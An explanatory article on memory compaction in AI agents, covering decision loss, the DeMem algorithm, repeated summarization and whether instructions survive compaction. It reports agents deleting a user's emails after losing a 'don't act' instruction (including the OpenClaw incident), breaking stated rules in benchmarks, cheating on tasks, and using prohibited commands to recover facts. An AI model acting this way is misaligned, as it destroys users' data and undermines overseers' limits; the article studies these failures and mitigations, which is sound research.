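Decision loss measures distortion by its effect on the agent's decisions. Lin and colleagues trace the idea that information has value only relative to a decision to work by the statistician David Blackwell in 1951. Arumugam and Van Roy, whose agent decides what to learn about an unknown environment, credit Daniel Russo and Van Roy with linking this idea to rate-distortion theory in 2018. In that work, the distortion is the expected reward the agent gives up by taking some action instead of the best one.

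Arumugam and Van Roy point out that an agent willing to accept some loss never needs more information than one that insists on the best action, and usually needs less. If each of 1,000 actions is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes about ten bits. If a random half of the actions are nearly as good, one bit of information about the environment is enough to pick an action from that half.

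Arumugam and colleagues describe a related line of research that limits the information passing from the current situation S to the action A. The agent maximizes the expected value of its actions subject to I(S;A) ≤ R. Both lines concern what an agent learns or takes into account when it acts, while *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* applies decision loss to what an agent keeps from its history.

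In that paper's model, the agent has a history h and receives a query q, which might be a question from the user or the next choice in a task. Each possible action a has an expected reward μ_q(h, a) between 0 and 1. An encoder assigns the history to one of K memory states, and the agent chooses its action from the query and the state alone. K states can hold at most log₂ K bits. Decision loss is then the gap between two expected rewards:

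Δ_q(h, a) = max_a′ μ_q(h, a′) − μ_q(h, a)

The agent can't tell apart two histories in the same memory state, so it does the same thing in both. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* uses this to derive what it calls the exact forgetting boundary. A set of histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action has a gap of at most ε in all of them, regardless of how similar the histories look.

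### May the agent delete the files?

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. In one possible history the user allowed this, and in another the user told the agent not to do it without confirmation. The agent can delete the files or ask first.

| History | Value of deleting | Value of asking | Gap for deleting | Gap for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User allowed deletion | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
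| User forbade deletion without confirmation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the two histories share a state, the worst-case loss is 1 if the agent deletes and 0.2 if it asks. A developer who tolerates a loss of 0.2 can therefore use one state, but one who tolerates only 0.1 needs two, which takes one bit. Averaging the loss over the histories, instead of taking the worst case, could favour a different action.

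"Ask before deleting" is enough for the shared memory, which doesn't have to record what the user said. The same note would also work for a history in which the agent discovered that the files belonged to another team. A gist measure would keep that history separate from the other two because its meaning is quite different.

Histories that are compatible in pairs may not be compatible as a group. Suppose the agent has to send a job to one of three servers, and exactly one of them is down. There are three possible histories, one for each server that could be down. Any two histories share a safe action, because the server that is down in the remaining history works in both. But no server works in all three, so an agent with a single memory state would fail completely in at least one history, while two states are enough to avoid this.

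Compatibility also isn't transitive. Suppose only server 1 works in one history, only server 2 works in another, and both work in a third. The third history can share a state with either of the others, but those two can't share one. Methods that group histories by closeness can therefore merge incompatible ones.

For a given query, the number of states needed is the size of the smallest set of actions that includes a good enough one for every history. The paper proves that dividing the histories optimally is NP-complete, even when all the rewards are known, so no known fast method works in every case.

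Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) covers tasks in which each step has a required response. An agent must keep any distinction that can change a required response and may discard the rest. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that work in several environments. They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, any agent that is near-optimal in both must have a different memory in each at that point.

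### How DeMem divides its memory

The forgetting boundary assumes that the rewards are known, which they usually aren't. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* therefore introduces DeMem, an algorithm that learns them from feedback. In its theoretical form, DeMem works as follows:

1. It tries actions, records the rewards, and calculates a range of plausible values for each action in each situation.
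2. For every pair of situations, it calculates the smallest loss from a shared action that is consistent with those ranges. If even this exceeds a tolerance, it marks the pair as incompatible.
3. It divides the situations into at most K groups with no marked pair in the same group, raising the tolerance if K groups aren't enough.
4. It learns which actions work best for each group, and after a while it repeats the division with the new data.

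Two situations with no mark between them may still be incompatible, and, as in the server example, a group can be incompatible even when every pair in it is compatible. DeMem therefore also calculates an upper limit on the worst loss within each group, and the paper's performance guarantee depends on that limit. In small artificial problems where brute force could find the best division, DeMem matched it in 95% of learning periods with five states. With three states, its worst-case loss averaged about 9% above the minimum.

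DeMem's version for language models stores up to ten short text summaries, called slots. When a question arrives, it picks the slot whose embedding is most similar to the question's, and a language model answers from that slot. To decide whether two questions can share a slot, DeMem has the model answer both from several candidate slots. Two other models score the answers against reference answers. If no candidate works well enough for both questions, DeMem splits the slot, provided fewer than ten are in use.

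This version still chooses a slot by similarity of description, and that was its weakest step. On a set of conversations with annotated evidence, the researchers attributed a loss of at most 0.035 to having too few states, 0.024 to details missing from the chosen summary, and 0.047 to choosing the wrong slot.

### Results on long conversations

Most of the tests use LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long, multi-session conversations. The researchers first checked whether similarity predicts which evidence can share a memory. For 1,000 pairs of questions, they compared the embeddings of the relevant parts of the conversation. They then merged the evidence for both questions, cut it to the length limit, and counted how many of the two questions a model could still answer. The rank correlation between similarity and this measure of compatibility was only 0.103, where 0 means no relationship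 and 1 a perfect one.

The result gives good reason to distrust similarity as a proxy, but it doesn't test the forgetting boundary, because it uses a different notion of compatibility. Two questions are compatible here if the evidence for both fits into one memory of limited length, whereas in the theory two histories are compatible if they call for the same action in response to the same query.

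On LoCoMo, DeMem gave the answering model 83% of the evidence that annotators had marked as necessary, compared with 66% for retrieval by embedding similarity with the same amount of text. Someone who knew the right evidence in advance could have fit 89% into that amount of text. DeMem's advantage over similarity retrieval was largest for questions about time, at 81% against 54%, perhaps because passages about the same subject from different months look very similar.

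The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, as judged by two language models. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| System | Answers written by GPT-4o-mini | Answers written by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in context | 0.681 ± 0.053 | 0.763 ± 0.058 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.637 ± 0.115 | 0.693 ± 0.106 |
| Mnemis, the next best system | 0.888 ± 0.042 | 0.906 ± 0.039 |
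| DeMem | 0.911 ± 0.040 | 0.920 ± 0.038 |

DeMem leads Mnemis by 0.023 with GPT-4o-mini. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.026, so the lead could easily be chance. The lead is even smaller with GPT-4.1-mini. DeMem's leads over ordinary retrieval and over the full conversation are much too large to be chance. Mnemis searches a graph of the conversation at several levels and doesn't use decision loss, so a good descriptive memory can evidently do about as well as DeMem on this benchmark.

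A better test of the principle changed only how two existing systems select evidence, not the text they store. DeMem's selection method raised the score of ordinary retrieval from 0.637 to 0.725 and that of EMem-G, a graph-based system, from 0.737 to 0.799. The gain for EMem-G is about twice its standard error. The gain for ordinary retrieval is less certain because its scores varied more.

DeMem also had help that most of its competitors lacked, because reference answers influenced how it divided its memory. In a separate comparison with two systems that also learn from feedback, run with a smaller answering model, DeMem scored 0.490 and the other two scored 0.466 and 0.450.

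### Answers, queries and storage

Nearly all of these decisions are answers to questions. LoCoMo marks each answer right or wrong, so forgetting somebody's hobby lowers the score as much as forgetting a medical appointment. The main reason to prefer decision loss to the information bottleneck is that some errors matter more than others, and a benchmark that weights all errors equally can't test this. An experiment on the bank account and the report format would be more informative than another set of questions about conversations.

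The paper's one test on longer tasks, MemoryArena, covers shopping, travel planning, web search, mathematics and physics. DeMem completed 24% of the tasks on average, compared with 16% for an agent with a long context. Four retrieval systems averaged 20%, so the best of them may have matched DeMem. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs for this test.

DeMem's encoder receives the query along with the history. This makes the problem much easier, because the number of states needed for one query can't exceed the number of available actions. If the only choice is between deleting and asking, one bit is always enough, however long the history is. The encoder could work out the best action and store only that, whereas a compactor usually has to write its summary without the query.

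The budget counts only the text that reaches the model when it answers, not what the system stores elsewhere. That makes sense if the context window is the bottleneck, but then "forgetting" only means leaving something out of one answer. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) makes this separation explicit. Its system keeps the original observations in an archive and decides which to use for each question, so a person's former employer can be left out of most answers but used for a question about the past. *Dude, Where's My State?* instead counts external files and any memory the agent can retrieve as retained, so by its standard a system with a complete archive has forgotten nothing.

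Stored material also changes what is worth keeping in context. Lin and colleagues show that a pointer to an archived record can be valuable even if it contains no information about the answer, because it makes the record easier to find. The information bottleneck would assign the pointer no value if the target variable were the answer. Decision loss can capture this benefit, but only if the value of an action accounts for the effort of looking things up.

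### Where do the rewards come from?

The loss in the deletion example depends on the value of 0.8 for asking. If asking is worth v when the user has already allowed the deletion, the loss from merging the two histories is 1 − v. With a patient user, v might be 0.95, and the agent could safely forget which instruction it had received. With a user who hates interruptions, v might be 0.5, and one bit of memory would prevent a loss of 0.5. The theory takes these values as given and provides no way to find them.

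DeMem learns rewards from feedback after each action. Benchmarks supply that feedback through reference answers, but an agent on a real task may get it late or not at all. The method tolerates random errors in the feedback. When the researchers reversed 20% of the scores, accuracy on LoCoMo fell only from 0.911 to 0.889. They didn't test feedback that was wrong in a consistent direction, as it might be if users praised quick answers and rarely noticed missing ones.

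Even with good feedback, the value of a single memory is hard to estimate. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) estimates it by intervening on what a system retrieves. On LoCoMo, a given memory is needed for about one question in thirty, so averaging its value over all questions makes even an essential memory look almost worthless. Using each memory's highest value on any question makes nearly every memory look useful. Weighting the questions by their similarity to the next question would avoid both problems, but that requires knowing the next question.

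A system that keeps a useless memory can still delete it later, but deleting a useful one is permanent and prevents the system from correcting its estimate of the memory's value. *Causal Memory Policy* proves that, under its assumptions, the best rule deletes a memory only if its estimated value is clearly negative relative to the uncertainty in that estimate. The longer the memory might have stayed useful, compared with the time until the next chance to delete it, the larger the required margin. If there is too little evidence to estimate a memory's value, the rule keeps it, though a system with full storage can't always do so.

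## Unknown future questions and repeated compaction

Decision loss measures the cost of forgetting for a given query. But an agent's memory has to serve many queries, and the compactor usually writes it before any of them arrive. A single loss for the whole memory therefore also needs a probability for each query:

expected loss = Σ p(q) · E[d_q(X, Z)]

Here p(q) is the probability of query q, and d_q is the loss from answering q with the memory Z instead of the full history X.

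Two compactors can use the same d_q for every query and still keep different things, because they assign the queries different probabilities. Suppose one compactor for the accounting agent predicts that the next task will be a payment, while another predicts an audit of failed transfers. Both assign the same penalties to losing an invoice number and losing the time of a transfer. If there is room for only one of these, the first compactor keeps the invoice number and the second keeps the time. Probability and penalty enter the expected loss only as a product, so a query with a 1% chance and a penalty of €1,000 counts as much as one with a 50% chance and a penalty of €20.

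*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), a study of coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need. The prediction has to cover more than the current goal because, as *You don't need long context* (2026) notes, a programmer's feedback can start new work. *Slipstream* (2026) adds that the agent itself has to discover what to do next, so nobody can list its future needs when it compacts.

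If only the summary remains, the agent can't distinguish between histories that share it, as *KVMem* (2026) points out. The agent therefore can't repair a wrong prediction.

### A lower bound on wrong answers

Colaco and Lahjouji write the compactor's problem as

min E[ℓ(U(Z, Q), Y)] subject to rate(Z) ≤ B

Q is the query, Y is the correct answer, U is the model that answers from the memory, ℓ is the penalty for its answer, and B is the budget. The average runs over histories, queries and answers, so the problem depends on how probable each query is.

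They then derive a lower bound on P_e, the probability of a wrong answer, from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to uncertainty:

P_e ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|𝒴|

H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question but not the history, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. A memory of B bits removes at most B bits of uncertainty, so at least H(Y|Q) − B bits remain. By Fano's inequality, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + P_e log₂|𝒴| bits, where P_e is the probability of a wrong answer. The first term covers whether the answer is wrong, and the second covers what the right answer is if so. Rearranging gives the bound P_e ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|𝒴|.

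Suppose the question asks for an invoice number, a million numbers are equally likely, and the memory holds eight bits. H(Y|Q) and log₂|𝒴| are both about 19.9, so the bound gives an error rate of at least 55%. The actual error rate is at least 99.97%, because eight bits have only 256 possible states and can therefore lead to at most 256 of the million numbers.

### Sixteen facts and one question

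Colaco and Lahjouji also say that a compactor that doesn't know the query has an effective budget of roughly B − H(Q), where H(Q) is the entropy of the query. They call H(Q) "the precise price of not knowing the query". A small example shows that this formula does not hold in general.

Suppose a history contains sixteen independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the agent must later recall one of them, chosen at random. The entropy of the question, H(Q), is then log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A compactor that knows the question needs to store one bit. If not knowing the question added H(Q) bits, a compactor that doesn't know it would need five.

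| What the memory stores | Bits | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The one fact that the question will ask for | 1 | 0% |
| All sixteen facts | 16 | 0% |
| Eight facts, with guesses for the rest | 8 | 25% |
| Five facts, with guesses for the rest | 5 | 34% |

Perfect recall takes 16 bits when the question isn't known in advance, so not knowing it adds 15 bits instead of 4. With 1,000 facts, it would add 999 bits, while H(Q) would be only about 10. A code that spreads its errors over all the facts, as in the coin-flip example, does better than storing a few facts exactly, but not by enough to make the formula correct. The best eight-bit code gets at least 15% of answers wrong, and the best five-bit code at least 18%.

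A message telling the compactor which of the sixteen questions is coming takes 4 bits. The extra memory needed without that message depends on how much the answers have in common. If the sixteen questions were different wordings of the same question, H(Q) would still be 4 bits, but one bit of memory would answer all of them, so no extra memory would be needed.

The Fano bound doesn't capture this penalty either. For true-or-false facts, H(Y|Q) is at most 1 and log₂|𝒴| is 1, so the bound reduces to P_e ≥ −B, which is always true. The bound also allows the memory to use all B bits for whichever question arrives. For sixteen independent facts that are equally likely to come up, the memory can hold only B/16 bits about each on average, so replacing B with B/16 gives a stronger bound. If the facts were sixteen invoice numbers and the memory had 20 bits, the original bound would allow perfect recall.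 The stronger bound gives an error rate of at least 89%, close to the 94% that results from storing one number and losing the other fifteen.

*Context Compaction Theory* gives an exact but more abstract answer by proving that the minimum budget equals the task's one-way communication complexity. This is the length of the shortest message that someone who has seen the history can send to someone who has seen only the query, so that the second person can answer within a given error. Computer scientists have worked out this quantity for many tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent records which outside software packages a project uses, and a user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. The user could name any package, so a memory that always answers correctly must hold enough information to recover the full list of packages the project uses.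 In the usual case, where a project uses few of the possible packages, that takes about as much space as storing the list uncompressed.

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) defines one rate-distortion problem for compressors that see the query and another for those that don't. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) constructs a family of query distributions. A compressor that knows which distribution applies can serve it easily, but the paper proves that a compressor that must serve all of them makes large errors if it halves the context.

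### Guessing the questions

Experiments on compressing a model's internal cache of the text it has read show how much knowing the question can help. *VarRate* (2026) tested SnapKV, which uses the question to decide which cache entries to keep. With a fifth of the cache, SnapKV scored 45.8 on a set of sixteen long-text tasks, against 46.0 with the full cache. It lost 13 to 15 points when it had to compress the text without the question. Expected Attention, which was designed for this situation and estimates future queries, lost nearly 22 points, so estimating future queries badly may be worse than not estimating them at all.

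A compactor could instead have a model write plausible questions about the text and compress for those. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes this method, called self-study, but cites an earlier experiment in which it added little beyond asking the model to repeat the text.

Even a correct forecast of future questions doesn't help if the compactor can't use it. *Context Compaction Theory* reports a test in which Anthropic's compaction service summarized a Claude Opus 4.8 context containing 15,000 web addresses. The prompt specified that every later question would be whether a particular address had been on the list. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, or nearly one bit per address. At that size, a Bloom filter, a standard data structure that stores an approximate record of a set, would get about a third of such questions wrong. The model got 51% to 56% wrong, no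 better than guessing, although it got only 2% wrong with the whole list in context. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and Canadian hockey sites, which didn't help with the stated questions. The test covers one service and one unusual task, for which a program that builds a Bloom filter would have been a better compactor.

### Compacting the same memory again

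Long-running agents compact repeatedly, and each new summary usually starts from the previous one. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors then grow super-linearly because a mistake in one summary affects the next, so doubling the compactions more than doubles the errors. They expect errors to stay flat if the agent can retrieve the original text.

In a test of this, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, read a long document in chunks and compacted its memory at intervals. The document contained twelve facts. In one version, each summary overwrote the working memory. In the other, an archive kept every chunk, and the system retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall was about 0.95 with the archive at every compaction frequency, and between 0.33 and 0.56 without it.

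The large gap is unsurprising because the archive stores everything, the model is very small by 2026 standards, and finding the right chunk is easy when there are only twelve facts. The data don't establish super-linear growth in loss. Recall was lowest at the highest compaction frequency, but the summaries had already lost about half the facts at the lower frequencies. A simple model of repeated loss predicts that the growth slows down. If each compaction keeps 90% of the remaining facts, the agent has lost 10% after one compaction, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

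Larger studies from 2026 fit the slowing curve better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran frontier models on software and research tasks that took hours. In one set of tasks, the opening message stated three rules, and a judge model checked how many each summary still contained.

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
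| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The first compaction removed nearly as much as the next nine combined. Even the later rise may be partly due to the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and dropped the most rules, so it probably produced a disproportionate share of the later summaries.

A single compaction can also remove every fact the agent will need. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent without a separate memory store went through 108 compactions, and 106 of the summaries contained none of the ten facts it would need for its final report. The other two contained all ten because one of the agent's searches had accidentally brought the facts back into its context. One more compaction removed them again.

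Repeatedly rewriting an agent's memory can make the agent perform worse than it would with no memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested an agent on 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% with a memory consolidated over one pass through the material, and 38.5% after ten passes.

However, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that after every rewrite of their memory, most models used as data-analysis agents still had 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. Predicting what to keep may be easier here than in most tasks, because an agent with a fixed question can tell which values it will need. The rewriting also raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, and some agents kept rechecking values that were still in memory.

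Results for finished tasks also vary. Salle and colleagues found no relationship between the number of compactions and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.3-Codex did worse after about eight. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 tasks that had been solved in all three trial runs before compaction. Average accuracy after compaction was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a task solved three times might still fail on a fourth attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain most of it.

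Salle and colleagues attribute their result to the files that an agent leaves on disk. Their benchmarks have a fixed objective, and the agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its code and notes.

### Archives postpone the choice

Those files work as a reversible memory, from which an agent can recover dropped detail. An archive of the full history lets the agent recover more, since it can wait for the query before deciding what to look up. In the example with sixteen facts, an archive holds all sixteen bits outside the context window, and the agent brings in only the one it needs. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that a reversible memory is at least as good as an irreversible one with the same budget. This holds only if the budget excludes the archive and the search works.

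*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) gives the agent a tool that searches a complete log of its history for patterns of text. The tool matches characters, not meanings, so the agent has to guess the log's wording. If the accounting agent searches for "unpaid bill" and the log uses "outstanding invoice", the search misses the entry.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions with a user, about 122,000 tokens in all. The table shows four of the systems, all run with the model gpt-6-luna. Lower figures are better.

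| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of raw text, searched by similarity | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Running summary | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Notes managed by the model | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The archive lost nothing, but as similar entries accumulated, the search increasingly returned the wrong ones. The archive also kept every old version of a fact, and the search often failed to return the current one. Someone still has to decide how the search selects passages for the limited context window. This is the original compression problem again, except that the query is now known. The notes that the model managed itself did best overall, so an archive isn't always the better choice. However, Zhu and colleagues found that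 memories with a tight size limit lost facts under every model they tested.

### Does the agent know to look?

An archive is useful only if the agent consults it, but a task may depend on a stored fact without mentioning it, as when a user asks the agent to write to "my gym". Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse on such requests than on direct questions about the same facts. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

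Salle and colleagues tested an archive on longer tasks. Before each compaction, their system saved the entire context to a file and told the agent where to find it. This did no better than an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on a paper-replication benchmark, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38. The agent in *Delivery, Not Storage*, however, recovered its ten facts by searching old session files, using commands its instructions prohibited. Its final task required the ten facts, which made it clear that something was missing.

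Woolford and Suzuki point out that an agent which doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it. They studied a session in which a coding agent had decided how to solve a problem but had not yet written any code. They restarted the session many times from that moment with different compactors, and counted how often the agent kept to its decision.

| Compactor | Way to recover old text | Runs that kept the decision |
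|---|---|---|
| None (full history in context) | Not needed | 15 of 15 |
| Transparent-compact-pi, their own design | Search by a second agent | 24 of 35 |
| Pi-vcc | Search tool | 12 of 35 |
| Ordinary summary | None | 13 of 35 |

The search tool in pi-vcc gave it no advantage over a summary that offered no way to recover the original material. Transparent-compact-pi did better, but it differs in several ways. It keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible comments word for word, tells the agent what kinds of material it removed, and can search the agent's earlier private reasoning, where the decision was written down. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the guidance about what was missing, 20 of 35 runs kept the decision, a drop that could be due to chance. Without access to the old reasoning, 40 of 70 did, still well above the rates for the other two compactors. The visible comments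 therefore seem to account for much of the better result, perhaps because they reminded the agent of its plans. These results come from one session, though the same pattern appeared when a second model continued it.

An archive doesn't remove the need to choose what stays in context, because the agent needs enough there to realize that it should search. An agent that has forgotten the number it needs to pay an invoice will notice when it tries to pay, but one that has forgotten a prohibition on emailing the supplier can write and send the email without noticing that anything is missing.

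## Goal preservation: keeping instructions and limits

The risk that an agent will unknowingly break a forgotten prohibition is the main reason to give instructions a loss function of their own. Goal preservation covers the assigned aim, standing limits, permissions, and commitments the agent has yet to carry out. A simple version of the measure is

d(X, Z) = Σ w_g · 1[Z loses or alters g]

The sum runs over every instruction g still in force at the end of the history X, because a user can lift a limit or replace an aim halfway through a task. The penalty for losing g is w_g, and the bracket equals 1 if the memory Z loses or alters g and 0 otherwise.

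Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study one part of goal preservation, which they call side constraints, in *Lost in Context Compaction*. A side constraint governs how the agent carries out a task and keeps applying in later steps. Removing it leaves the task intact, so an agent that has lost one can still make good progress.

A memory can keep an instruction's words, its force, or both. "Supplier emails need the user's sign-off" shares few words with the accounting agent's original instruction but permits the same actions. "The user likes to review emails" turns the limit into a preference. An instruction copied word for word can also lose its force, for instance if the summary lists it under a finished step. Even when the memory preserves an instruction, the agent can still break it.

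### A 5% chance of a prohibition

The file-deletion example, in which deleting forbidden files has a loss of 1 and asking unnecessarily has a loss of 0.2, shows how minimising average loss can drop a rare limit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user forbade deletion, and the histories with and without the prohibition share a memory state. Always deleting then has an average loss of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and always asking has an average loss of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Deleting has the lower average loss until the chance of a prohibition exceeds one in six. Asking still has the lower worst-case loss, at 0.2 compared with 1.

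Distinguishing the two histories in memory would remove the remaining average loss of 0.05. If the agent needs a certain file path half the time, and having to find it again adds a loss of 0.2, remembering the path reduces average loss by 0.1. If the memory has room for only the path or the prohibition, minimizing average loss therefore means forgetting the prohibition. Colaco and Lahjouji warn that two memories with the same budget and the same average distortion can behave completely differently on the queries that matter.

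These numbers make an unauthorized deletion only five times as bad as an unnecessary question. For irreplaceable files the ratio might be 1,000, so the problem may be the numbers rather than the averaging. But minimizing average loss permits any forbidden action whenever its expected loss is low enough, and a user who forbids something usually doesn't mean that.

The table compares three alternatives to the plain average when the two histories share a memory state.

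| Rule | Loss from deleting | Loss from asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.05 | 0.19 | Delete |
| Average loss, with violations counted four times | 0.20 | 0.19 | Ask |
| Worst-case loss | 1 | 0.2 | Ask |
| Average loss, with violations ruled out | Not allowed | 0.19 | Ask |

Using heavier weights is the smallest change, but the right weight depends on the probability. A weight of 4 is just enough at 5%, but at 1% the weight must be about 20. A weight set for one kind of task could therefore fail on another where prohibitions are rarer.

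Worst-case loss needs no probabilities, but it would make the agent ask before deleting even if only one user in a million had forbidden deletion. It also depends only on the largest loss, so if some other mistake with a loss of 1 is unavoidable, the worst case is 1 whether or not the memory keeps the prohibition. *Context Compaction Theory* avoids this by fixing an acceptable error for every query in advance, but a small budget may make those limits impossible to meet.

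A hard constraint allows only memories that never lead to a forbidden action, and the one with the lowest average loss is chosen. With one memory state, the agent has to ask, for an average loss of 0.19. With two states, it can delete when allowed and ask when not, so one more bit reduces the loss to zero. A constraint worded as "at most 5% of runs may break a rule" would permit the agent to delete every time, because only 5% of users forbade it. The limit must apply only to runs in which a prohibition exists. A hard constraint can be impossible to satisfy if the memory budget is too small for all the rules and there is no safe default such as asking.

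The remaining remedy is to copy the instructions word for word into every new context instead of compacting them. This doesn't require probabilities or penalties, though someone still has to decide which text to copy. It guarantees that the instructions stay in the context, but not that the agent follows them, and it leaves less of the budget for everything else. In the accounting example, the 15-token prohibition would take up half of the 30-token summary.

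### Do instructions survive compaction?

Wang and colleagues first tested a single limit in 100 sessions. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, but was instructed not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on but did not authorize any deletion.

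The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the limit in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the limit (37%). Repeating the limit in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Since the prompt to continue came only after compaction, it may have caused some of the deletions.

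*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the cause better by making the same forbidden request under different conditions. The benchmark has nine tasks with rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not spending more than $100. A program, rather than a judge model, checks each action for a violation. Seven models each attempted every task three times per condition.

| Condition | Share of runs that broke the rule |
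|---|---|
| Rule visible in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |
| History compacted, rule exempt and reinserted | 0% |

For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summaries by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put the rule back. In another test, the same model broke the rule in 7% of runs with a summary it had written itself and in 53% with one written by DeepSeek's model. Each condition had only 15 runs, but the difference is large and suggests that an agent's compliance depends heavily on which model writes its summary.

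Chen deliberately set a tight word limit, so the 30% figure is not a forecast for ordinary use. When summaries could be up to 300 words long, 88% of them kept the rule and 7% of runs broke it. With a 15-word limit, 23% kept it and 28% of runs broke it, so the tight limit explains part of the loss.

The effect of compaction also depends on the reader's prior. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as writing only in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned many of the general norms in training, but training doesn't teach them that a particular company routes its status reports through a certain channel.

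### Which instructions go missing

In Wang and colleagues' larger benchmark, the compactors kept only 17% of the side constraints on average. The researchers inserted 15 constraints into 150 long histories, normally in the first user message. On one set of agent histories, retention was about 90% when the context was 10,000 tokens long and fell steeply as the length approached 100,000. Marking a constraint as important helped, but it raised retention only from 9% to 22% for gpt-oss-120b with a prompt modelled on Anthropic's.

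Part of this loss may be reasonable, because the longest chat histories joined about 128 separate conversations, and a compactor could well drop a formatting request from the first one as out of date. That doesn't explain the loss of constraints from real software issues, because the agent was still solving the issue that contained them. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these 126 constraints.

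Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They extracted 269 instructions from 44 sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to touch. A second judge model put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the sixfold difference between types.

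The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task but may omit limits, which it needs only to continue the task correctly. The agent's files also show what the user asked it to build, but not which directories the user told it to leave alone.

Models differ a great deal in how many rules their summaries omit. In the software tasks with three rules against cheating, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. All three models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Losing the rules didn't start the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

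### Keeping the rules in a separate list

Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a list, which the system appended to each summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. They then had a model choose between two actions or answers, one of which respected the constraint. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with an ordinary summary, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% with the list added. Prompting the compactor to look for constraints also helped, but in the chat histories this kept fewer than 40% of them, compared with 90% for the separate list.

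Chen's version reinserts the exact rule, about 47 tokens, after every compaction. This ended the violations in the table above, and agents still completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Exempting a clear rule from compaction therefore didn't make the agents too cautious. However, the rules in this test were short and explicit, and Chen notes that the method can't protect a limit that nobody has stated in quotable form.

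### The OpenClaw inbox

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on a reported incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, wrote that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had begun deleting her emails. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. In her account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and OpenClaw lost her instruction in the process.

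Fortune (2026) reported that speakers debated the incident on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The claim that the agent acted on Yue's inbox against her wishes seems well supported, since she also posted screenshots. The cause is less certain. Yue said in a follow-up, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to her.

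Her screenshots also show the agent continuing after messages such as "Do not do that". If the compaction had already happened by then, it can't explain why the agent ignored these new instructions. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but it doesn't show that compaction caused this one.

### Drifting from a goal that is still in view

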